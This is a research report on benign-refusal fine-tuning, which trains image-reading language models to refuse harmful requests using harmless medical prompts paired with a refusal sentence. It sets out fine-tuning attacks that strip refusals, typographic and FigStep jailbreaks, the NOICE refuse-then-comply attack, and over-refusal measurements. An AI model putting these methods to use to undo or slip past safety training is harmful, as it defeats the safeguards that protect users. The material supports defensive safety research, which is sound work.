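# Fine-tuning on harmless prompts with refusal answers: what it protects against and what it does not

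## Why can a model that refuses harmful requests stop refusing after more training?

Benign-refusal fine-tuning is a method for making a language model refuse harmful requests more reliably without showing it any. Developers take a set of harmless prompts, replace some of the answers with a fixed refusal sentence, and train the model a little further on the mixture. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method for models that answer questions about pictures. It seems odd, since a model could presumably learn from such data to refuse everything. Whether it makes sense depends on what the model had lost before this training, and so on how models learn to refuse and how further training can make them stop.

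### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of writing to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then turn it into a chat model in two steps, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The second adjusts the model toward answers that people prefer when they compare several. Either step can teach refusal. In one of their setups, Guo and colleagues trained a model on roughly 10,000 harmful prompts paired with explicit refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it then answered none of the harmful requests in their test. A set of only 256 safety examples had the same effect.

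Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the target answers:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $x$ a prompt, $y$ its target answer, $y_t$ the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's weights. A target token that the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights to make the target tokens more probable. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so other tokens there become less probable. For example, if the target opens with "Here is", then "I'm sorry" becomes a less probable way to start the answer to that prompt.

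The formula contains no term for prompts outside $D$, so fine-tuning a model to summarise emails does not also train it to keep refusing requests for malware. Because the same weights produce both answers, whether the model still refuses depends on how the changes to those weights affect its response to malware requests.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. A popular cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to some of them:

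$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is often as small as 8, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction with $r = 8$ has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. People use LoRA mainly to save memory, but it also confines the change to a few directions. Guo and colleagues argue that this limits how much training disturbs whatever the refusals depend on.

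### Harmless training can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on ordinary instruction data can make chat models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on such data. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, covering eleven kinds of use that the developers' policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, weakened safety somewhat less. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the models might forget their earlier safety training, or training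 only on helpful answers might counteract it.

Newer models also have this problem. Guo and colleagues found in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 6.2% of harmful requests before full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and 75.4% afterward, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

More training does not always weaken refusal. When Guo and colleagues repeated the 100-example run with LoRA, the figure was 2.4%, slightly lower than before training; with 5,000 examples it reached 44.8%. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used LoRA, in a much shorter run on 1,000 Alpaca examples, and found almost no harm. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mean harmfulness rose from 1.01 to 1.13 on a five-point scale where 1 is a clear refusal. The two studies used different test prompts and judges, so their numbers are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that the damage depends heavily on how many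 weights the training can change and how long it runs. In any case, a developer cannot infer a model's safety after adaptation from its safety at release, which is the starting point of *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026).

### Why models that read images are a special case

A multimodal model here means a language model joined to an image encoder. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe three parts. The image encoder, usually a variant of a network called CLIP, turns a picture into lists of numbers. A connector, now often a small neural network, converts those lists into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model then produces the answer. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the conversion into a shared space "alignment" and the combining of the two inputs "fusion". Alignment in this sense is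 unrelated to safety alignment.

Builders usually start with a finished chat model, which often already refuses harmful text requests, and train the combined model in two stages. In the first stage, the connector learns from pictures with captions. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, both the connector and the language model learn from a large collection of questions and answers about images. This stage is meant to teach the model to recognise things, reason about them and read printed text. People compiling the collection want answers that show understanding and have no obvious reason to include questions the model should decline, so safety examples are scarce, especially in the training data for models from academic groups.

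Visual instruction tuning trains a language model on hundreds of thousands of prompts with pictures attached. Practically every target is a direct answer, so almost no examples raise the probability of a refusal. Wang, Guan and colleagues call the resulting tendency to answer every request a compliance bias. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues joined Llama-2 to a CLIP encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a visual instruction dataset. The share of replies given the worst grade rose from 0% to 18.8%, a larger increase than the same model showed after training on Alpaca or Dolly.

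Compliance bias may not be the full explanation. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, harmful questions paired with unrelated pictures. It answered only about 5% of those on illegal activity and 2% of those on hate speech. It answered far more when the pictures showed the subject of the question. If any image were enough to make the model comply, the unrelated pictures should have done so too.

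### Three kinds of "benign" training data

Researchers use the word "benign" for training sets that affect a model quite differently because their answers differ. All of these sets contain only harmless prompts, and a filter for harmful content could pass every one.

Harmless training prompts are most often paired with normal, helpful answers, as in the ordinary data Qi and colleagues trained on. The effect of this data on refusals ranges from negligible to severe, depending partly on the prompts. Wang, Hu and colleagues studied harmless prompts that a model tends to refuse by mistake because something in the wording resembles a dangerous request. Training the model to answer these prompts has to overturn a refusal, and they found that this change can carry over to harmful requests. Mean harmfulness for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 2.82 after this training, compared with 1.13 after training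 on ordinary Alpaca data.

In benign-refusal fine-tuning, some of the harmless prompts have a refusal as their correct answer. This report calls that answer a refusal target, and the fraction of training examples that have one the refusal share. The remaining examples are ordinary data, included to keep the model from refusing everything. When Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model only on a single refusal sentence, it gave that sentence in reply to everything, including harmless questions.

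In a few datasets, the answers begin as refusals and then go on to help. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe an attack of this type, called NOICE, which gets past defences that protect only the first few tokens of a reply. Its training answers can open much like refusal targets, but the model learns nearly the opposite behaviour, which is to state a refusal and then comply.

### Three threats

A developer may remove a model's refusals by accident. For example, a school might have a chatbot fine-tuned for its pupils, and nobody checks whether the new version still refuses harmful requests as the old one did.

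An attacker can also send harmful prompts to a finished model, worded or presented to get an answer, without access to the weights. Li and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker can see, and call this query-only case black-box access. For multimodal models, the typical example is the typographic attack, which puts the harmful request in an image instead of the text prompt.

Third, someone may deliberately retrain the model to stop refusing, which is called a fine-tuning attack. The attacker needs either the model's weights, as with open models, or a vendor that accepts customers' training data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples for under $0.20, and the share of its replies given the worst grade for harmfulness rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

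A defence against one of these need not help with the others. Benign-refusal fine-tuning is a round of training that the defender carries out before releasing the model. It could plausibly repair an accidental loss of refusals, and its inventors tested it against harmful prompts. But someone who retrains the model after release may undo the defence, and good results on prompts are little evidence of whether it would survive.

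### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Its complement on the other side is over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests. Four test sets supply most of the prompts:

- **MM-SafetyBench**, by Liu and colleagues, has 1,680 harmful or sensitive questions in 13 scenarios, each with three images, for 5,040 image-text pairs.
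- **FigStep** is a typographic attack that moves the harmful wording out of the text and into a picture.
- **XSTest**, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote by hand, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.
- **AdvBench**, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions.

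Researchers still have to decide whether each reply is an answer or a refusal. One method is string matching, in which a program searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Another method, which takes more computation, is to have a second language model, called the judge, read the request and the reply and grade the harm.

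String matching and a GPT-4 judge can give very different results on the same replies. For the Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues got 44.55% from string matching and 31.8% from GPT-4, partly because they counted only the judge's worst grade. String matching also makes errors. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one concluding that no such link exists. String matching scored this as a success because it contained no refusal phrase, while the judge gave it the mildest grade. The gap can be much larger. In one of the models that Wang, Hu and colleagues deliberately weakened, 94% of replies to AdvBench had no refusal phrase, but the judge's mean grade was only 2.47 out of 5.

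String matching also makes the reverse mistake of counting helpful replies as refusals. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, string matching classified the helpful reply as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". They compared string matching and GPT-4 as a judge with human readers, and found errors in both automatic methods. For a version of the Mistral-7B model with a safety instruction added, people counted full refusals on 87.5% of the unsafe prompts and partial refusals on another 9%, while string matching found 67% and GPT-4 about the same. GPT-4 also declined to classify eleven replies because they were too unsafe. However, every method ranked the models in the same order.

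Multimodal tests are also harder to score, because a model that misreads the picture and describes it, or goes off topic, has neither refused nor helped. Liu and colleagues therefore report the refusal rate separately from attack success. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they report 72.14% attack success for LLaVA-1.5-7B on their strongest version of the images. Wang, Guan and colleagues, who used string matching, report 96.37% for the same model and benchmark. The teams' methods may have differed in other ways, but string matching would be expected to give a higher figure because it can count off-topic answers as successes. When Wang, Guan and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard, their success rates fell because it did not classify some of the benchmark's topics as harmful.

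They have a point about the topics. Five of the 13 scenarios concern political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. In these, Liu and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if it voices a political opinion or omits a professional disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed between 79% and 95% of these without an image, so images can hardly be the cause. Averaged over only the other eight scenarios, the 72.14% falls to about 56%. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), a study of a different defence, uses only eight scenarios because text-only models already do badly on the rest. A drop in attack success within one study that scores replies the same way throughout is therefore far better evidence than a difference between two studies' headline figures.

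## How is a model trained to refuse using only harmless prompts?

The obvious way to counter a multimodal model's compliance bias is to train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* with a dataset they named VLGuard, and it worked well. Wang, Guan and colleagues removed several features of the dataset, one at a time, to find out which were responsible, but the models still refused almost every harmful request. That led them to try a dataset with no harmful requests.

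### The VLGuard dataset

Zong and colleagues first looked for harmful material in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The classifier Llama Guard flagged 247 examples, so they removed these and retrained the model. The retrained 7B version still answered 22.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, down from 26.5%. Vicuna, the language model inside it, answered 9.5% on its own.

They therefore built a set of refusals to add. VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images from five existing collections, which include hateful memes, deceptive adverts and personal photographs. A version of GPT-4 that can read images judged whether each was harmful. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction and a refusal. For a harmless image, it wrote two questions, one to answer and one to refuse. For example, a harmless picture of a woman listening to a musician is paired with a question to answer about what her expression suggests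 and a question to refuse about personal details of the people shown. The refusals explain what is wrong with the request and average roughly 50 to 90 words, depending on the category.

The paper's text reports 977 harmful images and 1,023 harmless ones, but one of its tables reverses the numbers. Either way, there are about 3,000 question-answer pairs, and 2,000 of the answers are refusals because each of the 2,000 images has exactly one refusal.

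Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard with 5,000 examples from a model's original training data and fine-tuned the released model on the mixture. This reduced the share of FigStep attacks that LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with from 90.4% to zero. They also trained on a 500-image sample without any privacy examples, and the model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test set, so it did not need an example of each kind of harm. When they replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, FigStep still succeeded 87% of the time.

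### Removing one feature at a time

Wang, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned four released models with LoRA: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and two LLaVA-NeXT models, one built on Mistral-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B. All but one of the training sets included 5,000 randomly chosen ordinary examples.

Researchers tested several possible reasons why VLGuard works. One was that a model might learn what is harmful by seeing an acceptable and an unacceptable question about the same picture. To check this, they split those conversations into separate examples, and in another run dropped the acceptable questions. To see whether harmful images matter, they swapped all the pictures for random harmless ones. To see whether the explanations in the refusals matter, they replaced every refusal with the same short one, and in another run used a stock opening followed by an arbitrary reason.

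In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench and the second is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered. Both are percentages based on string matching.

| Training data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 96.37 / 92.0 | 97.80 / 90.0 | 100 / 94.8 | 96.07 / 90.4 |
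| VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.18 / 77.2 | 0.36 / 77.6 | 0.18 / 87.6 | 0.12 / 82.8 |
| Conversations split | 0.18 / 78.8 | 0.36 / 77.2 | 0.24 / 86.0 | 0.18 / 82.8 |
| Acceptable questions dropped | 0.18 / 76.8 | 0.18 / 76.8 | 0.48 / 81.6 | 2.80 / 82.8 |
| Images swapped | 0.18 / 79.2 | 0.18 / 82.0 | 0.24 / 86.4 | 0.06 / 86.4 |
| One short refusal | 0.12 / 70.8 | 0.42 / 78.0 | 0.24 / 86.4 | 0.71 / 76.8 |
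| Arbitrary reasons | 0.12 / 78.0 | 0.54 / 78.0 | 0.99 / 84.4 | 0.12 / 78.4 |
| VLGuard without ordinary data | 0.05 / 52.0 | 0.12 / 61.6 | 0.12 / 43.2 | 0.12 / 60.4 |

MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time against models trained on any of the altered versions of VLGuard. FigStep attacks had succeeded at least 99.8% of the time against all four released models. After training, they succeeded at most 0.12% of the time, except against the Llama-3 model trained with swapped images, where the rate was 38.4%. Wang, Guan and colleagues note this result without explaining it. VLGuard's memes and adverts often have words printed on them, so swapping the images may have removed practice at refusing text inside a picture. But the other three models were trained with the same swap and still refused every FigStep request.

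These results do not show that the content of safety data is unimportant in general. Attack success rates were so close to zero that one version of the data could hardly do better than another, and a harder attack might have revealed a difference. Each run also removed only one feature of the data. After the image swap, for example, many of the text prompts were still harmful, though others had probably become harmless. One VLGuard instruction is to follow the medical advice in the image, which is not dangerous when the image is a random photograph. Part of that run was therefore probably benign-refusal fine-tuning already.

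Leaving out the ordinary data had a much larger effect. The models then refused at least 99% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but answered only 43% to 62% of the safe ones. Zong and colleagues had seen the same effect. Their model answered 41.6% of safe prompts after training on VLGuard alone and 80.8% when they added the 5,000 ordinary examples. Ordinary text-only data from Alpaca worked just as well, at 81.1%.

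About two thirds of the answers in VLGuard are refusals. Wang, Guan and colleagues took the over-refusal as a sign that the proportion of refusals, more than their content, drives what a model learns. The comparison is not a clean test of that idea, because dropping 5,000 examples also shortens the training and removes most of its variety. Still, it suggested an experiment that keeps the proportion and discards all the harmful content. In the abstract for CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, they write that correcting the imbalance "is enough to address" the safety gap for images. Another version of the abstract has the more careful "could narrow".

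### The training data

The harmless prompts come from LLaVA-Med (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a collection of conversations about medical images. The images are figures from biomedical articles, including chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans and photographs of tissue. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from the captions, without seeing the images. In one version of the dataset, it also used sentences from the article that mentioned the figure.

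Wang, Guan and colleagues had 9,348 usable conversations and drew 2,000 at random. From each they kept one question and discarded the rest of the conversation. They avoided questions with openings such as "What about", which make no sense without the question before. They then replaced the answer with this sentence, leaving off the full stop:

> I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request

They combined these with 5,000 ordinary examples from the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, a collection of about 665,000 conversations. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) lists its contents, which include descriptions and discussions of photographs, questions about text on book covers, exercises in locating objects, and many questions with one-word answers. Around 40,000 of the conversations are text-only exchanges with ChatGPT, so a random draw of 5,000 should include about 300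 of them.

The refusal share is therefore

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 5{,}000} \approx 28.57\%$$

VLGuard with its 5,000 ordinary examples has the same share of conversations that contain a refusal, so the two datasets can be compared fairly. Refusals make up a smaller share of all answers, because the LLaVA-1.5 collection merges questions about the same image into one conversation, while every refusal example has a single question. For illustration, if an ordinary conversation had five answers on average, refusals would make up 2,000 of 27,000 answers, or about 7%.

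Training starts from the released model and uses LoRA, with three passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 164 weight updates. The rank $r$ is 128, so the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about a million trainable numbers, a sixteenth of the full matrix. A run takes around two hours on four or eight GPUs. Wang, Guan and colleagues applied this to both LLaVA-1.5 models, the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT, and Yi-VL-6B. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from above 93% to below 6% on all four. The researchers did not report results for the finished method on the Llama-3 model, the only one whose defence had depended on the pictures.

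### One example before and after

Li, Wong and colleagues print a conversation that shows how the modification works, which may or may not be among the 2,000 that were drawn. It is about a chest CT scan showing a large hollow lesion, and it has three questions: where the lesion is, whether it extends into the chest wall, and what a lesion of this kind is.

Suppose the random choice falls on the first question.

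| | Original conversation | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Image | CT scan of the chest | The same scan |
| Question | "Where is the lesion located?" | The same question |
| Target | The back of the right upper lobe of the lung | The refusal sentence |
| Other questions | Two more, with answers | None |
| End of the answer | A stop token, which the model learns to produce | No full stop or stop token |

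The second question, whether "it" extends into the chest wall, would have been a worse choice. The question is unclear on its own, but it does not begin with one of the phrases that Wang, Guan and colleagues say they avoided.

Nothing about the question calls for a refusal, and the released model would almost certainly have tried to answer it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.001 as the first word and each of the other eight words a probability of 0.9, since the rest of the sentence is easy to predict once a reply has begun that way. If each word is one token, the first word adds 6.9 to the loss and the other eight together add about 0.8. Nearly nine tenths of the loss therefore comes from the first word, so training mainly pushes the model to begin a refusal. This pattern agrees with research on text-only models, cited by Wang, Guan and colleagues,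 in which the training signal came mainly from the first few tokens of an answer. It could also explain why long and careful explanations added so little to VLGuard.

### The loss, and why the sentence has no ending

For a refusal example with image $v$, question $q$ and refusal tokens $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(r_j \mid v,\, q,\, r_{<j})$$

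This is the supervised fine-tuning loss from the previous section with the image written separately. The notation differs from that of Wang, Guan and colleagues, who use $m$ for the length of the prompt in their text and for the length of the refusal in their formula. The last token in the sum, $r_k$, is the end of the word "request".

Ordinary training examples also teach a model when to stop. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA, compute the loss on the answer and on the stop token after it. For an ordinary answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the sum therefore has one more term:

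$$L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n+1} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid v,\, q,\, a_{<t}), \qquad a_{n+1} = \text{stop}$$

A conversation with several answers adds up these terms for each of them.

Wang, Guan and colleagues leave the stop token out of the refusal loss because they were concerned about overfitting. If the stop token were included, the model would be trained on the same complete reply 6,000 times over the three passes and would probably learn to output only that sentence. Without a target after "request", the model continues as its other training makes likely, usually with a full stop and then an explanation.

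The models' explanations for refusing can be quite specific, although the refusal examples contain no explanations. When the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B was shown a picture labelled "chemical weapons" and asked how to make the product, it gave the refusal sentence and added that developing such weapons is illegal and immoral. The 13B version described the people in gas masks. Other explanations were poor. For a picture about a persistent headache and fever, the 13B model called the image "not appropriate for a public forum". Yi-VL-6B and LLaVA-NeXT also refused reliably but explained themselves less well. Wang, Guan and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary data, which they had to take from LLaVA-1.5 because the original training data for those two models are not public.

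The open ending also makes the scoring less certain. A model could produce the refusal sentence and then give the harmful answer, as a model trained on the NOICE data does, and string matching would count the reply as a refusal. None of the replies that Wang, Guan and colleagues print do this. But their attack success rates for the fine-tuned models come from string matching, so a second check on whole replies would have been useful.

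### What each ingredient contributes

The choice of medical prompts matters a great deal. Wang, Guan and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this time attaching the refusals to prompts from the LLaVA-1.5 collection itself, so that the refused and answered questions were of the same kind. ScienceQA, in the table below, is a set of multiple-choice questions from school science.

| Refusal examples, with 5,000 ordinary ones | Released model, no further training | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
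|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal share (%) | – | 2.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench attack success (%) | 96.4 | 78.0 | 58.3 | 48.5 | 29.8 | 16.9 |
| FigStep attack success (%) | 100 | 92.8 | 73.2 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| ScienceQA accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.2 |

With 2,000 refusals, the model lost about 15 points on ScienceQA, compared with one or two for the medical version. The model was also less safe, with an attack success rate of 16.9% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 5.6% for the medical version.

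The loss suggests why accuracy suffers. When the refused and answered questions come from one collection, a model cannot predict which ones have a refusal as the target, so the best fit is to make refusal somewhat more likely for all of them. When only the refused questions are medical, the model can fit both kinds by treating them differently, so the medical images seem to keep refusals from spreading to everyday questions. But many LLaVA-Med questions ask for a description of an image, and the fine-tuned models refuse such requests more often.

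A model could fit the training set perfectly by learning to refuse questions about medical scans, but that would not stop a typographic attack. The training data contain no information about which requests are harmful. If the model refuses harmful requests in particular, it must have learned to distinguish them before fine-tuning.

The ordinary data prevent blanket refusal and also preserve the model's ability to answer questions about images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains another model to refuse harmful requests and uses a separate dataset for each of these purposes. One has borderline requests, which touch on safety topics but are harmless, so the model should answer them. The other has routine exercises in locating objects. One ablation removes the first set to measure what the borderline requests contribute. Wang, Guan and colleagues did not deliberately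 include any borderline requests, and they never trained on benign refusals without ordinary data. Their evidence that ordinary data are necessary comes from VLGuard, and the collapse described earlier, after training on refusals alone, occurred in a text-only model.

They also did not compare their loss with one that includes the stop token, and they compared a single short refusal with longer ones only on VLGuard's harmful prompts. The medical images are the only source of refusal examples they tried from outside the ordinary data, so it is unclear whether pictures of birds or circuit boards, for example, would have worked as well.

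They varied the number of refusals but kept the ordinary data fixed, so the share rose with the number, as the table shows. Another experiment helps separate the two. Wang, Guan and colleagues repeated all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual instruction tuning with benign refusals mixed in, equal to 2% of the ordinary data in one run and 5% in another. Even 2% is about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as in the short fine-tuning, yet the protection was much weaker. This suggests that the share matters more than the number, although these runs also trained all the language model's weights instead of using LoRA.

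Harmful examples work even as a small share of the training data. Zong and colleagues had also mixed VLGuard into the full instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it made up only 0.3% of the data, and FigStep attacks never succeeded against the resulting model. When more than 30,000 benign refusals made up 5% of the data instead, the attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time. Wang, Guan and colleagues accept that refusals without any safety knowledge probably need to make up a high share of the data to work. Their ablations of VLGuard could not have revealed this difference because the share of refusals was high in all of them.

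## How well does it protect models that read images?

Benign-refusal fine-tuning stopped nearly all the attacks that Wang, Guan and colleagues tried. The table compares four released models with versions trained on VLGuard or on benign refusals, each mixed with ordinary data. The numbers are attack success rates for MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, where lower is better, and accuracies for the other two tests. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about photographs they took.

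| Model | Training | MM-SafetyBench (%) | FigStep (%) | VizWiz (%) | ScienceQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 96.37 | 100 | 55.10 | 70.12 |
| | VLGuard | 0.18 | 0 | 56.36 | 70.12 |
| | Benign refusals | 5.60 | 0.20 | 55.92 | 69.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 97.80 | 99.80 | 57.34 | 74.89 |
| | VLGuard | 0.36 | 0 | 56.77 | 72.62 |
| | Benign refusals | 1.79 | 0 | 58.77 | 73.36 |
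| Yi-VL-6B | None | 93.51 | 99.60 | 66.20 | 70.12 |
| | VLGuard | 0.18 | 0 | 59.32 | 74.51 |
| | Benign refusals | 3.57 | 3.20 | 47.91 | 73.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | None | 99.88 | 100 | 64.98 | 78.57 |
| | VLGuard | 0.18 | 0 | 53.15 | 74.56 |
| | Benign refusals | 2.61 | 0 | 55.50 | 74.65 |

The paper's tables give slightly different figures for two starting values. The released 7B model scores either 70.12% or 69.46% on ScienceQA, and the Mistral model's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench is either 99.88% or 100%.

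The percentages for MM-SafetyBench fit a total of 1,680, so the researchers probably used one picture per question instead of all three. On that basis, the released LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 1,619 questions, the version trained on benign refusals answered 94, and the version trained on VLGuard answered three. VLGuard did better on this benchmark for every model, by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points. On FigStep the two methods were almost equal, except that Yi-VL-6B still answered 3.2% of the requests after benign-refusal fine-tuning. An attacker can try many requests and needs only one answer, so answering 94 questions is noticeably worse than answering three. Still, a developer with no harmful data could get most of VLGuard's benefit on these tests.

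### Effects on answering questions about pictures

The two LLaVA-1.5 models lost very little accuracy. Their VizWiz accuracy rose by about a point, and their ScienceQA accuracy fell by 1.0 and 1.5 points. The other two models, LLaVA-NeXT and Yi-VL-6B, lost 9.5 and 18.3 points on VizWiz.

Wang, Guan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary data caused the accuracy losses, since these data matched the original training data of only the LLaVA-1.5 models. LLaVA-NeXT fits this explanation, because it lost even more accuracy with VLGuard training, 11.8 points. The explanation fits Yi-VL-6B less well, because that model lost only 6.9 points with VLGuard. Mismatched ordinary data might account for a loss of about that size, but the benign refusals probably contributed to the other 11 points or so.

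Part of the drop may also come from how VizWiz is marked. A program compares the model's short answer with the expected one. The released Yi-VL-6B scored only 4.99% under the standard procedure because most of its answers ended in stray full stops and line breaks. It scored 66.20% after the researchers removed them. A model can therefore lose marks for changing its style or refusing, even if it understands the picture as well as before. Yi-VL-6B's ScienceQA score rose by three points after the same training, which suggests it had not become generally worse at reading images. The researchers do not report how many of the wrong VizWiz answers were refusals, which would help to explain the drop.

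### How many refusals are enough

Wang, Guan and colleagues tested whether a refusal share below 28.57% would be enough by training LLaVA-1.5-7B five times, with increasing numbers of medical refusals and the same amount of ordinary data each time. Small numbers of refusals had more effect on MM-SafetyBench than on FigStep. At the full 28.57%, the model resisted both. Accuracy on VizWiz and ScienceQA stayed close to its starting value throughout.

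The companion experiment, which attached refusals to LLaVA-1.5's own training prompts, showed the same pattern when the share of refusals was 2%. At 9.1%, however, FigStep attacks succeeded less often than MM-SafetyBench attacks. So no single share marks the point at which a model becomes safe, and a developer who tested only one kind of attack could easily choose too few refusals.

The same is true of tests for side effects. ScienceQA accuracy dropped sharply in the companion experiment, but VizWiz accuracy never fell by much more than two points, so testing only on VizWiz would have missed most of the damage.

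In these runs, a share of 28.57% was enough for one model and two attacks, but it may not be the best share, since the researchers tried nothing higher. Because they ran each setting only once, differences of a few points could also come from which examples happened to be drawn.

### Why refusals did less during full instruction tuning

In two runs with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wang, Guan and colleagues added the refusals earlier, during visual instruction tuning, so that the model would never acquire a compliance bias. The next table gives the results.

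| Refusals added, relative to ordinary data | MM-SafetyBench (%) | FigStep (%) | VizWiz (%) | ScienceQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.36 | 100 | 55.10 | 70.12 |
| 2% | 58.93 | 99.40 | 56.56 | 71.16 |
| 5% | 60.12 | 99.80 | 56.26 | 70.53 |

Fine-tuning on the refusals did not reduce accuracy, but it stopped only about two fifths of the MM-SafetyBench attacks and almost none of the FigStep attacks.

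The researchers attribute this to too low a share of refusals. The short fine-tuning has two and a half ordinary conversations for each refusal, while the 5% run has twenty. At 5%, nearly all of the training signal therefore still favours answering. Matching the 28.57% share would take about 266,000 refusals, eight times as many as in the 5% run, for which the researchers already had to split up the medical conversations to find enough single questions.

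However, the share does not seem to be all that mattered, because 5% worked very slightly worse than 2%. In the companion experiment, a smaller increase, from 2.0% to 3.8%, helped considerably.

The length of the training may be part of the answer. A full pass through the instruction data makes more than 5,000 updates, over thirty times as many as the short fine-tuning, and changes all of the language model's weights. That might be enough for the model to learn a narrow rule of refusing questions about medical images and answering everything else. More medical refusals would then reinforce the rule without protecting against anything new. This would also explain why VLGuard worked in full instruction tuning even at a tiny share, since a narrow rule learned from harmful requests is useful against other harmful requests. This is only a guess, but it could be tested by asking the 5% model new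 medical questions and checking whether it refuses nearly all of them.

The difference between the two benchmarks may have a simpler cause. The text of some MM-SafetyBench questions hints at harm, for instance by asking how to do something without leaving a trace, even though the activity is named only in the picture. FigStep's text is a harmless request to fill in a numbered list. A model that is slightly more likely to refuse could pick up the hints in MM-SafetyBench and find none in FigStep.

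### What phrase matching can miss

All of these attack success rates come from string matching, which also counts off-topic and harmless answers as successes. When Wang, Guan and colleagues scored the released LLaVA-1.5-7B with Llama Guard instead, its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 33.92% rather than 96.37%, partly because Llama Guard does not classify some of the benchmark's topics as harmful.

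No figure for clearly harmful answers was published for the fine-tuned model. It is probably low, since only 5.6% of that model's replies lacked a refusal phrase. The improvement is therefore very likely real, but the share of clearly harmful answers may have fallen from about a third to a few percent, which is a much smaller drop than a fall from 96%.

A larger comparison on text-only models also suggests that string matching mostly exaggerates attack success. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied string matching and Llama Guard to 91,090 replies to harmful prompts, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653 of them. In 92% of the disagreements, the reply had no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. The other 8%, roughly 770 replies, must have contained a refusal phrase but been rated unsafe.

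Replies of that second kind make up under 1% of the total in the comparison, but they are the main concern here because benign-refusal fine-tuning does not constrain how a reply ends.

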